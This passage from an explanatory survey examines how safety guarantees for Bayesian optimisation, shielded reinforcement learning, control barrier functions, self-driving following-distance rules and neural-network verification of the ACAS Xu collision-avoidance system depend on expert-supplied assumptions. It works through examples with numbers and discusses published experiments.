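| SafeOpt, norm set to 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO (described below) | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

Final performance measures how far the program climbed from the safety threshold towards the best possible result.

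The average rates of unsafe runs are much less alarming than the worst cases. With the norm set to 2.5, the average was even slightly below the guaranteed limit of 1%. But the theorem's limit applies to every function that satisfies its conditions, not just to the average. An engineer tuning a single machine cannot tell in advance whether it resembles the average function or the worst one.

A confidence band that fails to contain the true function does not always cause harm. In a separate test with β = 2 and randomly chosen measurements, the true function left the band somewhere in about 27% of cases on average, though the rate varied widely between functions. Only 4% of the SafeOpt runs with β = 2 were unsafe. The two tests differ in design, but their results fit the first section's point that many failed assumptions do no damage.

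The kernel can be wrong too. Fiedler and colleagues kept the norm at 10 but gave the program a length scale four times too long, and in many runs it again tried unsafe settings. A mismatch like this between an expert input and what it is meant to describe is called a *misspecification*. Engineers often adjust the length scale during ordinary Bayesian optimisation, but the safety theorem assumes it is fixed and correct from the start.

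### Why a very cautious bound does not solve the problem

An engineer who does not know the norm could choose a very high bound, but the table shows that this stops more runs from getting started. Even with the correct norm, about 30% of runs never got started, because the band was too wide for any new setting to qualify. Doubling the assumed norm increased this to 68%. Tokmak and colleagues give an example in which the assumed norm is five times the true one, and the algorithm cannot certify any setting as safe.

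An engineer also cannot easily tell which values are cautious. Most people who work with robots have a sense of whether 2 metres per second is fast for a human hand, but not of whether 20 is a high norm for the performance of a drone's controller. Whether 20 is high also depends on the kernel.

With β = 2, SafeOpt usually got started and found better settings than it did with the correct constants, which helps explain why the heuristic became popular. Someone who tested the program on a few typical functions might see no violations and conclude that the theorem was merely too pessimistic. Fiedler and colleagues accept that people can find a good β by trial and error, but point out that this changes the problem. SafeOpt is meant for machines on which even one failure is unacceptable, and a wrong β could cause one during tuning.

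### Safety from a slope limit alone

Fiedler and colleagues proposed an alternative called Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimisation, or LoSBO. It still uses a Gaussian process to choose promising trials, but not to decide which settings are safe. Suppose a trial at setting x gives the measurement y, and no measurement error is ever larger than E. LoSBO accepts a new setting x′ if:

y − E − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h

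The proof takes one line. If f is the true performance, then:

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ y − E − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h

The first inequality follows from the limit on the slope. The second is true because the measurement cannot exceed the true value by more than E. The third is the rule for accepting a setting. The starting settings are safe by assumption, so every later setting is safe too.

In the earlier example, L was 10 and the threshold was 0. If a trial of one setting gives a measurement of 5 and E is 0.5, LoSBO accepts every setting within 0.45 of that setting. This calculation doesn't use the kernel, the norm or β, so engineers can adjust them to find good settings faster without affecting safety. The guarantee also holds with certainty instead of with high probability. In the experiments, LoSBO used β = 2, had no unsafe runs and performed better than every version of SafeOpt.

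LoSBO still needs a safe starting point and correct values for L and E. The original SafeOpt also required L, but LoSBO removes SafeOpt's assumptions about the kernel and the norm. In exchange, LoSBO needs a strict limit on measurement errors, whereas SafeOpt's theorem also allows normally distributed errors, which have no maximum size.

Engineers can at least discuss a slope limit. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and say that practitioners must judge case by case whether it is reliable. Measurements on the machine can't establish that, for the reason given in the first section, and each measurement is also a trial that must already be safe.

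The experiments give little evidence of how well people could choose L. Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from functions they had created and added a 10% margin, but nobody can calculate it this way for an unknown machine. Their tests with wrong inputs changed only the kernel, which cannot affect LoSBO's safety. The absence of unsafe runs therefore only confirms what the proof already implies for a correct L. LoSBO also found good settings, which is more informative because the researchers had no proof that it would explore well and suspected that it might not in some unusual cases.

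Even choosing E involves practical judgement. Near the threshold, a safe setting can produce a measurement that looks unsafe and triggers a costly emergency stop. To avoid false alarms, Fiedler and colleagues set E to twice the largest possible error. This makes the algorithm more cautious than the proof requires, and they leave the choice to the user.

### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers have kept the norm but tried to estimate it. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object that the slope limit and the noise limit are usually unknown as well. Their method generates thousands of random functions that fit the measurements so far, calculates the norm of each, and requires B to be at least the average of these norms plus a margin for sampling error. The algorithm can become less cautious as measurements accumulate, because this minimum can fall. In an example with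 a true norm of 1, it fell from 5.71 after 5 measurements to 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

The calculation is valid only if the true norm is no higher than the average norm of infinitely many such random functions. This average depends on human choices, such as the limit on the size of the random functions' coefficients. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that some functions violate the condition, especially if the true norm is very large, measurements are few and the limit is too low. They chose a generous limit and added a neural network that separately estimates the norm. Their theorem covers the norm estimate, but they left a safety proof for the whole algorithm to later work.

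Tokmak and colleagues supplied that proof in 2025 using a different estimate. They generate 1,000 random functions, rank them by norm, discard some of the highest as outliers and take the highest remaining norm as the estimate. The reasoning resembles that of conformal prediction in the previous section. If the true norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions, it is unlikely to be among the few highest.

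But a programmer chose the distribution of the random functions, while the true distribution depends on the machine. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption amounts to having a "sampling oracle" for the true distribution, and that in practice they impose a prior on the unknown function. In their experiments, this prior specified a kernel, a length scale, coefficients between −1 and 1, and a number of terms for each function. The method therefore replaces a guess about one number with a guess about a family of functions, which it narrows as measurements arrive.

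The resulting guarantee is also weaker than the one in the Fiedler experiments. The settings in the 2025 paper allow a 10% chance that the estimated norm is too low and a further 1% chance that the band fails for other reasons. The theorem therefore guarantees safety with a probability of only about 89%, and that guarantee itself holds with 99% confidence. The method did better in tests. The estimate was too low for 2 of 200 test functions, although those functions were also artificial. In six simulated control tasks, the method made no unsafe trials, while SafeOpt with a low guess for the norm often did. The method then tuned the controller of a real pendulum in 30 trials without a failure.

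Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) give the norm estimate a firmer mathematical basis in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*. They measure a function on finer and finer grids, calculate the lowest norm that fits the measurements on each grid, and estimate the limit of the sequence. Suppose the squares of these norms are 16, 19 and 20.5 as the spacing halves each time. The increases also halve, which suggests a limit of 22 and so a norm of about 4.7. For certain kernels and sufficiently smooth functions, they prove that the gap to the true value shrinks in a predictable way.

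The user must still judge that the function is smooth enough and the grids fine enough for the pattern to be reliable. The theory does not cover the Gaussian kernel, which Fiedler and colleagues used for their main SafeOpt tests. The method also needs error-free measurements and the freedom to measure anywhere safely. This is realistic when the function is itself a computer program, such as a slow controller that engineers want to replace with a faster approximation, but not when tuning a drone, where the problem is finding out which settings are safe.

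New safety theorems still take the norm as given. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) allows many more kinds of measurement error than SafeOpt but assumes that the user knows the norm. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a known upper bound on the norm and a safe starting point.

### What the real robots show

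The Fiedler experiments show that a guessed constant can cause frequent violations, but not that it usually does. The 28.6% figure is not an estimate of the failure rate on real machines, because the test functions had one variable and came from a mathematical recipe. A real drone's performance may vary more smoothly than these functions, which would make β = 2 safer than in the tests. It may also fit the chosen kernel badly, which would make β = 2 less safe.

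In their first set of experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues ran 30 trials on the real quadrotor with a multiplier of 2, and none fell below the safety threshold. They had also chosen the length scale, the expected size of performance changes and the noise level by hand before the flights. This result is compatible with the Fiedler results, in which 96% of runs with β = 2 were safe on average. It does not show that the risk was very low, because even with a failure rate of nearly 10% per trial, 30 independent trials would all be safe about 5% of the time. Fiedler and colleagues conclude from such reports that these algorithms are "cautious" in practice but do not guarantee that violations never happen.

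The quadrotor's one serious crash had a different cause. In a later experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues defined safety only by how closely the drone followed its target position. This led the algorithm towards aggressive settings, which amplify measurement errors and can make the drone unstable. After the crash, they limited the drone's rotation to 0.5 radians per second, and the algorithm then stopped before reaching the dangerous settings. Neither a correct norm nor LoSBO would have solved this problem, because the original safety constraint did not capture what makes a drone crash. The researchers needed their own knowledge of drones to choose a better constraint.

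## Safe reinforcement learning and the models built into its safeguards

SafeOpt decides whether one setting of a machine is safe to try, whereas a reinforcement learner makes a new decision many times a second. An action that does no harm at the time can make a later accident unavoidable. For example, a car driving fast towards a cliff breaks no rule until it goes over the edge, when braking is useless. A safeguard therefore has to predict the consequences of each action several steps ahead.

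*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* sorts the usual methods into three groups. Researchers can change the reward to encourage safe actions, add a separate cost that the learner must keep low, or block dangerous actions with a shield. With the first two methods, the learner learns from experience which actions are dangerous. A shield usually relies on a model that someone supplied before training began, so little of the safety may come from what the learner has learned.

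### How to compute a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, gave a general recipe:

1. Describe the environment in a simplified form with a finite number of states. This *abstraction* must be a sound over-approximation, but it needs no probabilities and can omit anything irrelevant to safety.
2. Write the safety rule in formal logic.
3. Treat the problem as a game in which the environment makes any move that the abstraction permits and the system responds with an action. Start with all the states that obey the rule, and remove any state in which no action is certain to lead to one of the others. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.
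4. While the learner runs, block every action that could lead outside the remaining states.

The main example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. The learner opens and closes an inlet valve and tries to use as little heating energy as possible. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. In the abstraction, an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out of the tank.

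If the learner opens the valve at 93 litres, the tank could contain up to 99 litres three seconds later. At 94 litres it could reach 100 and overflow, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 93. The tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve can open again, so the shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. The game has 602 states, and a computer found the shield in less than a second. The shield contains no information about energy use, which the learner has to discover.

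Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the abstraction is correct, the combined system never breaks the rule. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction. The safety proof doesn't depend on how well the learner has learned, so a shielded program that opened and closed the valve at random would have the same guarantee. All of the guaranteed safety in this design comes from the abstraction and the rule.

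The abstraction can be wrong. If the valve sometimes lets in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres could overfill the tank. The shield also stops blocking actions once an observation contradicts the abstraction. The system has to work only in environments that fit the abstraction, so every other case counts as a win in the game, and any action is acceptable. An engineer who wants protection in that situation needs a separate monitor and fallback, like those that supporters of guaranteed safe AI recommend.

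Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car, a submarine video game and the water tank. The shielded learners broke none of the safety rules and often learned faster, but they did not necessarily learn to be safe. When a shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the learner may keep choosing the unsafe action because it never sees the consequences. The researchers therefore keep the shield in place after training, as Yun and colleagues had to do with their drone's safety layer.

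Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs an approximate model of unsafe actions. They argue that such a model is unavoidable whenever the safe actions depend on the state of the environment.

### Control barrier functions

The recipe above needs a finite list of states. Control engineers usually work with quantities that vary continuously, such as speed and distance, and one of their tools is the *control barrier function*. This is a formula, b, that is positive inside a chosen set of safe states, zero at its edge and negative outside. A filter accepts a command only if:

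db/dt ≥ −k × b

In words, b may not fall faster than k times its present value. As the system nears the edge, b approaches zero, and so does the rate at which it may fall. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) explains that such filters "smoothly slow down any approach to the boundary of a known safe set". If the learner's command fails the test, the filter typically substitutes the closest command that passes.

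Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall x metres away, and an engineer wants it to stay at least half a metre from the wall. The simplest choice is b = x − 0.5. If k is 1 per second, the robot's speed in metres per second may not exceed x − 0.5. It can drive at 2 metres per second when 2.5 metres from the wall, but at only 0.5 metres per second when 1 metre away.

This filter works if the robot can change speed instantly. At 8.5 metres from the wall, it permits a speed of 8 metres per second. If the motors can slow the robot by only 2 metres per second every second, it needs 16 metres to stop and will hit the wall. An engineer who knows about this limit can subtract the braking distance from b:

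b = x − 0.5 − v² / 4

The robot's speed at 8.5 metres is then at most about 5.7 metres per second, slow enough to stop in time. The same theorem covers both filters, and only the engineer's knowledge of the motors distinguishes the safe one from the dangerous one. The engineer, not the learner, chooses the function, the equations of motion, the half-metre margin and the value of k.

### When a person sets a cost limit instead

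Constrained reinforcement learning requires much less knowledge in advance. A person defines a cost, such as 1 for each collision, and a limit on the average total cost per run. The learner looks for the policy with the highest reward that stays within the limit. Many algorithms do this by subtracting a multiple of the cost from the reward. They raise the multiple while the average cost is above the limit and lower it when it is below.

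In this approach the learner contributes to safety by finding out which actions cause collisions without being told, but it does this by colliding. The person who sets the cost and the limit largely determines what "safe" means. If every collision has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.1, a robot that collides once in every ten runs is acceptable, and bumping into a shelf counts the same as bumping into a person.

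Researchers who put a penalty into the reward have to decide how large it should be, and even a large one may not be enough. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) trained a learner to collect rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. Despite a strong penalty for crashing, the final policy of the learner without a shield was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. They explain that the frequent rewards outweighed the penalty.

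### A safe following distance, worked in full

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical driving rules for self-driving cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driving technology company, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted self-driving cars to cause at most one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. To show this by testing alone, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and repeat the test whenever it changed the planning software.

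RSS instead constrains the car's behaviour, and the same rules apply whether a reinforcement learner or a conventional program chooses the manoeuvres. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes RSS as less about how to drive safely than about "breaking down the ultimate goal" into conditions that people can check.

The simplest rule sets the distance a car must keep from the car in front. Let v be the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. The rear car takes a time t to respond and may accelerate by up to a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least r, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most f. The minimum safe distance is:

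d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2r − u² / 2f

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is at most 2 m/s², and the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

- During the response time, the rear car covers 12.5 + 0.25 = 12.75 metres and reaches 26 metres per second.
- If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 26² / 8 = 84.5 metres to stop.
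- The front car stops after 25² / 16 = 39.1 metres.
- The rear car must therefore start at least 12.75 + 84.5 − 39.1 = 58.2 metres behind.

If the designers assume that the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in 56.3 metres instead of 84.5 after the response time, and the required distance falls to 30.0 metres.

The proof is the same in both cases. If the gap falls below d, the rear car must respond as described and keep braking until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. The front car brakes harder, so once the two speeds are equal, the gap can only shrink until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula ensures that it is positive at the end. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe. The proof uses only the fact that r is less than f, so it cannot be used to decide whether 4 or 6 is the right value for a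 particular car.

The choice of values has a large effect on both safety and traffic. The last column below assumes that every car in a lane is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum distance.

| Rear car's assumed braking | Front car's hardest assumed braking | Minimum distance | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 30.0 m | about 2,570 |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 58.2 m | about 1,420 |
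| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 66.0 m | about 1,270 |
| 4 m/s² | No limit | 97.3 m | about 880 |

Suppose the designers assume the car can brake at 6 m/s², but its worn brakes deliver only 4. In the worst case, a car that keeps the 30-metre distance will hit the car in front at about 15 metres per second (54 km/h). Suppose instead that the brakes work as assumed and the car keeps the 58-metre distance, but the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. The cars then collide at about 8 metres per second (28 km/h).

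A manufacturer can measure its own car's brakes, but it cannot know how hard the car in front will be able to brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore assume a maximum, f, while accepting that some cars can brake harder. Without such a limit, they say, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were stationary, which would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set values such as f, to state what drivers are entitled to assume about each other.

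RSS's definition of safety is also a legal judgement. A car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot always avoid being hit, so RSS aims only to ensure that a self-driving car never causes an accident. Its rules formalise one interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care not to harm others. If everyone followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no collisions.

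*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) strengthened the proof by using a theorem prover to show that cars obeying the following-distance rule do not collide. It also derived monitors from the formal model to measure how well the model agrees with a driving simulation.

### A filter with no violations in training

Oh and colleagues tested their two safety filters on Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for testing safe reinforcement learning. In one task, a small wheeled robot drives to a target without touching four pillars or the surrounding walls. In the other, it drives as fast as it can around a circle without crossing the walls. With the better filter, the robot committed no violations in training across five runs of each task, and it earned at least as much reward as robots trained without a filter.

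Before training began, the filter had several kinds of information about the task:

- a formula for the distance to the nearest obstacle, which defined failure as coming within 2 centimetres of one;
- a fallback policy for avoiding failure, which another reinforcement learner had practised for 2 million steps;
- the simulator itself, which the filter used at every step to check what would happen if the robot took the proposed action and then followed the fallback policy for up to 100 steps;
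- the knowledge that a stationary robot is safe, so that any simulation in which the robot came almost to a stop counted as a success.

The robot also started each run in a safe position. The fallback policy had trained for 2 million steps, and Oh and colleagues compared the methods after 100,000 training steps on the first task and 150,000 on the second, so the fallback policy had trained for at least 13 times as long as the policy it protected. The count of zero violations covers only the main training, not the fallback policy's.

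As far as the descriptions show, neither baseline had the filtered learner's fallback policy, its simulated look-ahead or the information that stopping was safe. One baseline was a standard algorithm whose run ended whenever it broke a safety rule. The other, Constrained Policy Optimization, received the benchmark's cost signal and a limit on the total cost. It also had a smaller neural network than the other learners, with 64 units per layer instead of 256. The comparison therefore shows the value of a filter with this information, but not that the filtered learner was better at learning to be safe. A test of that would give the baselines the same fallback policy and simulator.

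The researchers' other filter relied on the fallback learner's own estimate of which states were safe, without simulating what would happen next, so its results help to separate what the learner had learned from what the simulator added. Oh and colleagues tried several cut-offs for this estimate and kept the one with the highest reward and the fewest violations. The robot still broke the rules sometimes, though less often than the baselines. Learning about danger therefore reduced violations, but eliminating them required the simulator and the known safe state.

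The paper's theorem is mainly about performance. It assumes a perfect filter, which blocks an action only if that action could take the system outside the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. Oh and colleagues prove that a suitable learner trained with this filter eventually does as well as the best possible safe policy. This is a valuable answer to the common worry that shields prevent learners from finding good solutions. The safety half of the theorem follows almost immediately from the assumption that the perfect filter exists. Numerical methods can compute such a filter for systems with up to about six continuous dimensions, but the robot's observations had 40 dimensions in one task and 72 in the other, so the researchers approximated the filter with neural networks.

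The filter also checked each action in the same simulator where the robot was learning, so its model of the world was exact. On a real robot, the simulator would be one more model that could be wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a traffic simulator can be accurate for one driving policy but not for another, because other drivers may react unexpectedly to unfamiliar behaviour. This problem does not arise in Safety Gymnasium, where the walls and pillars do not react to the robot.

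### Shields that accept some risk

The water-tank shield blocks any action that could lead to harm. In many environments every action carries some risk, so researchers have developed probabilistic shields meant to keep the total risk below a limit. Earlier versions assess each action separately, so several acceptable risks can add up to more than the limit.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem when the designers know the whole Markov decision process, including every transition probability. It also proves that, in general, no shield can keep the total risk within the limit without sometimes interfering with a policy that is already safe.

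Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe route and a shortcut with a 2% risk of harm, and the acceptable total risk is 1%. A policy of taking the shortcut in only one of the rooms has a total risk of 1%, which is acceptable, but a policy of taking it in both has a risk of 2%. When the robot is about to take the shortcut in one room, the shield cannot observe what it would have done in the other. If the shield allows the shortcut in both rooms, it allows the unsafe policy, and if it blocks the shortcut in either room, it interferes with a safe policy.

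Heck and colleagues therefore offer a choice of shields. An optimistic shield assumes that the robot would have behaved as safely as possible in the other room, so it never blocks a safe policy but may exceed the risk limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst and always stays within the limit, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a shield that accepts no avoidable risk. They also construct shields between these extremes, which stay within the limit and add permitted choices one at a time from a record of past behaviour. If the left-hand shortcut comes first in the record, the shield will allow it and block the right-hand one. Which safe behaviour the robot may use therefore depends on the order of the record, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one order to another.

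Few designers know every transition probability. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities by trying every action in every state many times in a simulator. They calculate a range for each probability and build a shield that keeps the risk below the limit even if every true value is the worst in its range. In their experiments, they had 95% confidence that all the ranges contained the true values.

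Suppose a model has 1,000 possible transitions. For 95% confidence that all the ranges are correct, each can have only a 0.005% chance of being wrong. If an action never causes harm in 1,000 trials, the upper limit on its probability of causing harm is still about 1.1%. After 20,000 harmless trials, the limit is about 0.05%. When the researchers used too few samples, the ranges were sometimes too wide to build a shield that met the required level of safety.

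A finite number of trials also cannot prove that an event is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designers know which transitions can happen or that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If the designers set this minimum at 1%, about 1,060 trials with the same outcome are enough to rule out any other outcome in the example above. But if they have overestimated the minimum and an event's true probability is 0.1%, the event would not appear in that many trials about 35% of the time, and the shield would then treat it as impossible.

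The experiments support the use of ranges instead of single estimates. When samples were few, a shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often failed to meet the safety requirement, while the cautious shields met it. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the evidence that the risk is below the limit comes mainly from the proof. The method also needs a setting where dangerous actions can be tried thousands of times without consequences. If that setting is a simulator, its developers have already supplied the transition probabilities.

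Brorholt and colleagues tried to avoid this by learning the probabilities during training. Their method updates its estimates at regular intervals and calculates a new shield each time. Because a cautious shield would stop the learner from testing uncertain actions, they let the learner choose a random action 5% of the time, even if the shield would have blocked it. The shield therefore does not fully protect the learner during training.

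The three methods still require a good deal of information from people:

| | Heck and colleagues | Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Brorholt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and actions | Supplied | Supplied, as a finite model of what matters for safety | Supplied |
| Which transitions are possible | Supplied | Supplied, or replaced by an assumed minimum probability | Supplied |
| Transition probabilities | Supplied | Learned in a simulator, with a statistical guarantee | Learned during training, with no guarantee at the default settings |
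| What counts as harm, and how much risk is acceptable | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Other choices | The type of shield and the order of the recorded behaviour | The simulator, the number of samples and the confidence level | How far ahead the shield looks, how often it changes and how much random exploration to allow |

One of these choices, the number of future steps over which the shield estimates risk, can matter more than all the learning. In the Brorholt experiments, the researchers set this number by hand. In one test, the learner had to choose between two roads and follow its choice for 100 steps. One road was safe, while the other was more rewarding but carried a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, the same as with no shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, it was never unsafe.

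A longer lookahead is not always better. In the gravity task, increasing it from 6 steps to 200 reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2. In a simulated task where one aircraft had to avoid another, the lookahead made almost no difference. The final policy was unsafe in about 8% of episodes at every setting, although the shield's risk limit was 5%. That limit applies to each state separately, regardless of the risk the aircraft has already taken, and when no action meets it, the shield allows those closest to the safest available. The default lookahead of 100 steps happened to match the length of the road, but a designer who did not know that length could not have worked out from the algorithm that 75 steps was too short.

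## Formal verification and the gap between the proved property and the feared harm

A shield checks a learner's actions while the system is running. Engineers can also try to prove, before a trained neural network is used, that its outputs are acceptable for every input in some range. Such a proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot. But someone has to write down the property to prove, and a proved property may have little to do with the accident people want to prevent. Aircraft collision avoidance illustrates this gap well because researchers have published most of the steps between the radar recordings and the proofs.

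### How a solver proves something about a network

The user gives a trained network, a region of inputs and a property of the output to a program called a solver. The solver proves that the property holds throughout the region, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

Many of these networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and its output is:

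y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂)

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1. A quick method bounds each unit's output separately at 1, which shows only that y is at most 2. The solver can then split the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the first unit passes on its input and y equals x₁. If x₁ is smaller, the first unit outputs zero and y equals x₂. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the property. If the user had asked for y to stay below 0.9, the solver would have returned a counterexample such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

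Checking a network with 300 units could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, far too many for any computer. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that avoids most of them. The solver temporarily allows values that violate a unit's rule, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only after several repairs have failed.

Research groups now compare their verification tools every year. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report that eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems in 2025 (*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). For the 2026 competition, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues ran every tool on the same cloud service to compare speed and scalability (*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). These contests show how quickly a tool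 can determine whether a property written by somebody else holds, but they are not designed to test whether that property was worth proving.

### From radar recordings to ten properties

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is "clear of conflict". It belongs to the ACAS X family, which the US Federal Aviation Administration began developing as a successor to TCAS, the system that large airliners carry. According to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), engineers wrote the TCAS rules by hand over many years, and nobody now knows the reasons for some of them.

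The ACAS X designers wanted to state their models and goals openly and let a computer work out the advice. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) models an encounter as a Markov decision process with a large penalty for a near collision and small penalties for alerting the pilot or reversing earlier advice. The computer works backwards from the moment of collision to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in every situation.

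The results depend on the assumptions people build into the model. In a simplified version where pilots take exactly five seconds to respond, the best advice with less than five seconds left is no alert, because no pilot could act in time. The real model allows for a wide range of delays. The designers also left approaches to parallel runways out of the model, since these are dangerous only if someone makes a mistake. An early version of ACAS X then issued 38% more alerts than TCAS during such approaches.

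Experts spent even more effort on the costs. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of tuning in 15 months for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners. In the first three rounds, the system gave fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but more that forced pilots to climb or descend. The team raised the cost of alerting and added a cost for advice that differed greatly from what the aircraft was already doing. By the ninth round, these disruptive alerts were 28% less common than with TCAS, and the estimated risk of collision was 59% lower. The computer found the best advice for each set of costs, but people changed the costs until they were satisfied with the system's behaviour.

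The estimate of risk depends on another expert input, the *encounter model*, which generates millions of realistic simulated encounters. Holland and colleagues used one based on nine months of US radar recordings. Such work uses a lot of data, and Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) list 427,367 encounters from 134 radar sites. Even so, the estimate is a poor guide to the risk from manoeuvres that were rare or absent in the recordings. People also chose the definition of a near collision, a separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

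Machine learning was used only at the end of ACAS Xu's design, to compress its table of scores. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a neural network to imitate the table, with extra penalties for errors that would change the advice. These penalties raised the share of turning advice that matched the table from 72–74% to 90–94%. A later design used 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. The safety of the networks' advice therefore depends almost entirely on the models and cost function used to compute the table.

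Katz and colleagues tested ten hand-written properties on the 45 networks. Five of them show the range of results:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 (low scores are good) | Proved for 41 networks; no answer in time for 4 |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | Proved for 1 network; false for 35 |
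| If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer in time for the one network tested |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the next is the same or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested |

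The researchers planned to retrain the network that failed the last property. But after finding 35 failures of the second property, they decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice. They may well be right, but expert judgement, not the proof, determined whether a violation mattered. De Millo and colleagues had warned about changing a specification to fit a program in this way.

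The third property sounds closest to preventing a collision. Its formal version covers aircraft that are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart, with speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. They are approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and will meet in less than a second. The strongest turn the system can advise, 3 degrees per second, would move the aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet in that time. The proof rules out an absurd output, but if both aircraft are at the same height, a near collision is inevitable whatever the network advises.

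### Trying to prove that the aircraft do not collide

Katz and colleagues deferred the question of whether following the network's advice prevents collisions. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) points out that answering it requires a model of how the aircraft move, because each turn changes what the network observes next. Engineers call verification that includes such a model *closed-loop* verification.

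Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a proof for the networks' whole operating range. They made the assumptions as favourable as they could: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows all advice exactly and at once, and the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed. Their method rounds each situation to the nearest point on a grid, so that a computer can run the networks on every point. It starts from every possible near collision and works backwards one second at a time, keeping only earlier situations in which the network would have given the advice that led there. If the search reaches a situation where the aircraft are still out of range of each other, about 10 nautical miles apart, the system can cause or fail to prevent a collision.

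The method usually found such a case in less than a minute. The collisions also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed the cases with the original networks and no rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster one behind it when the system turned it back into danger.

Bak and Tran then proved that the rounded version is safe if the aircraft using it flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. When they tried speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found another collision in the original system, at 964.1.

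None of this contradicts the proofs by Katz and colleagues. The networks can satisfy all the proved properties and still guide an aircraft into a collision, because each property concerns a single piece of advice and a collision results from a long sequence of advice. The networks were also an early prototype, so the result does not show that any system in service is unsafe.

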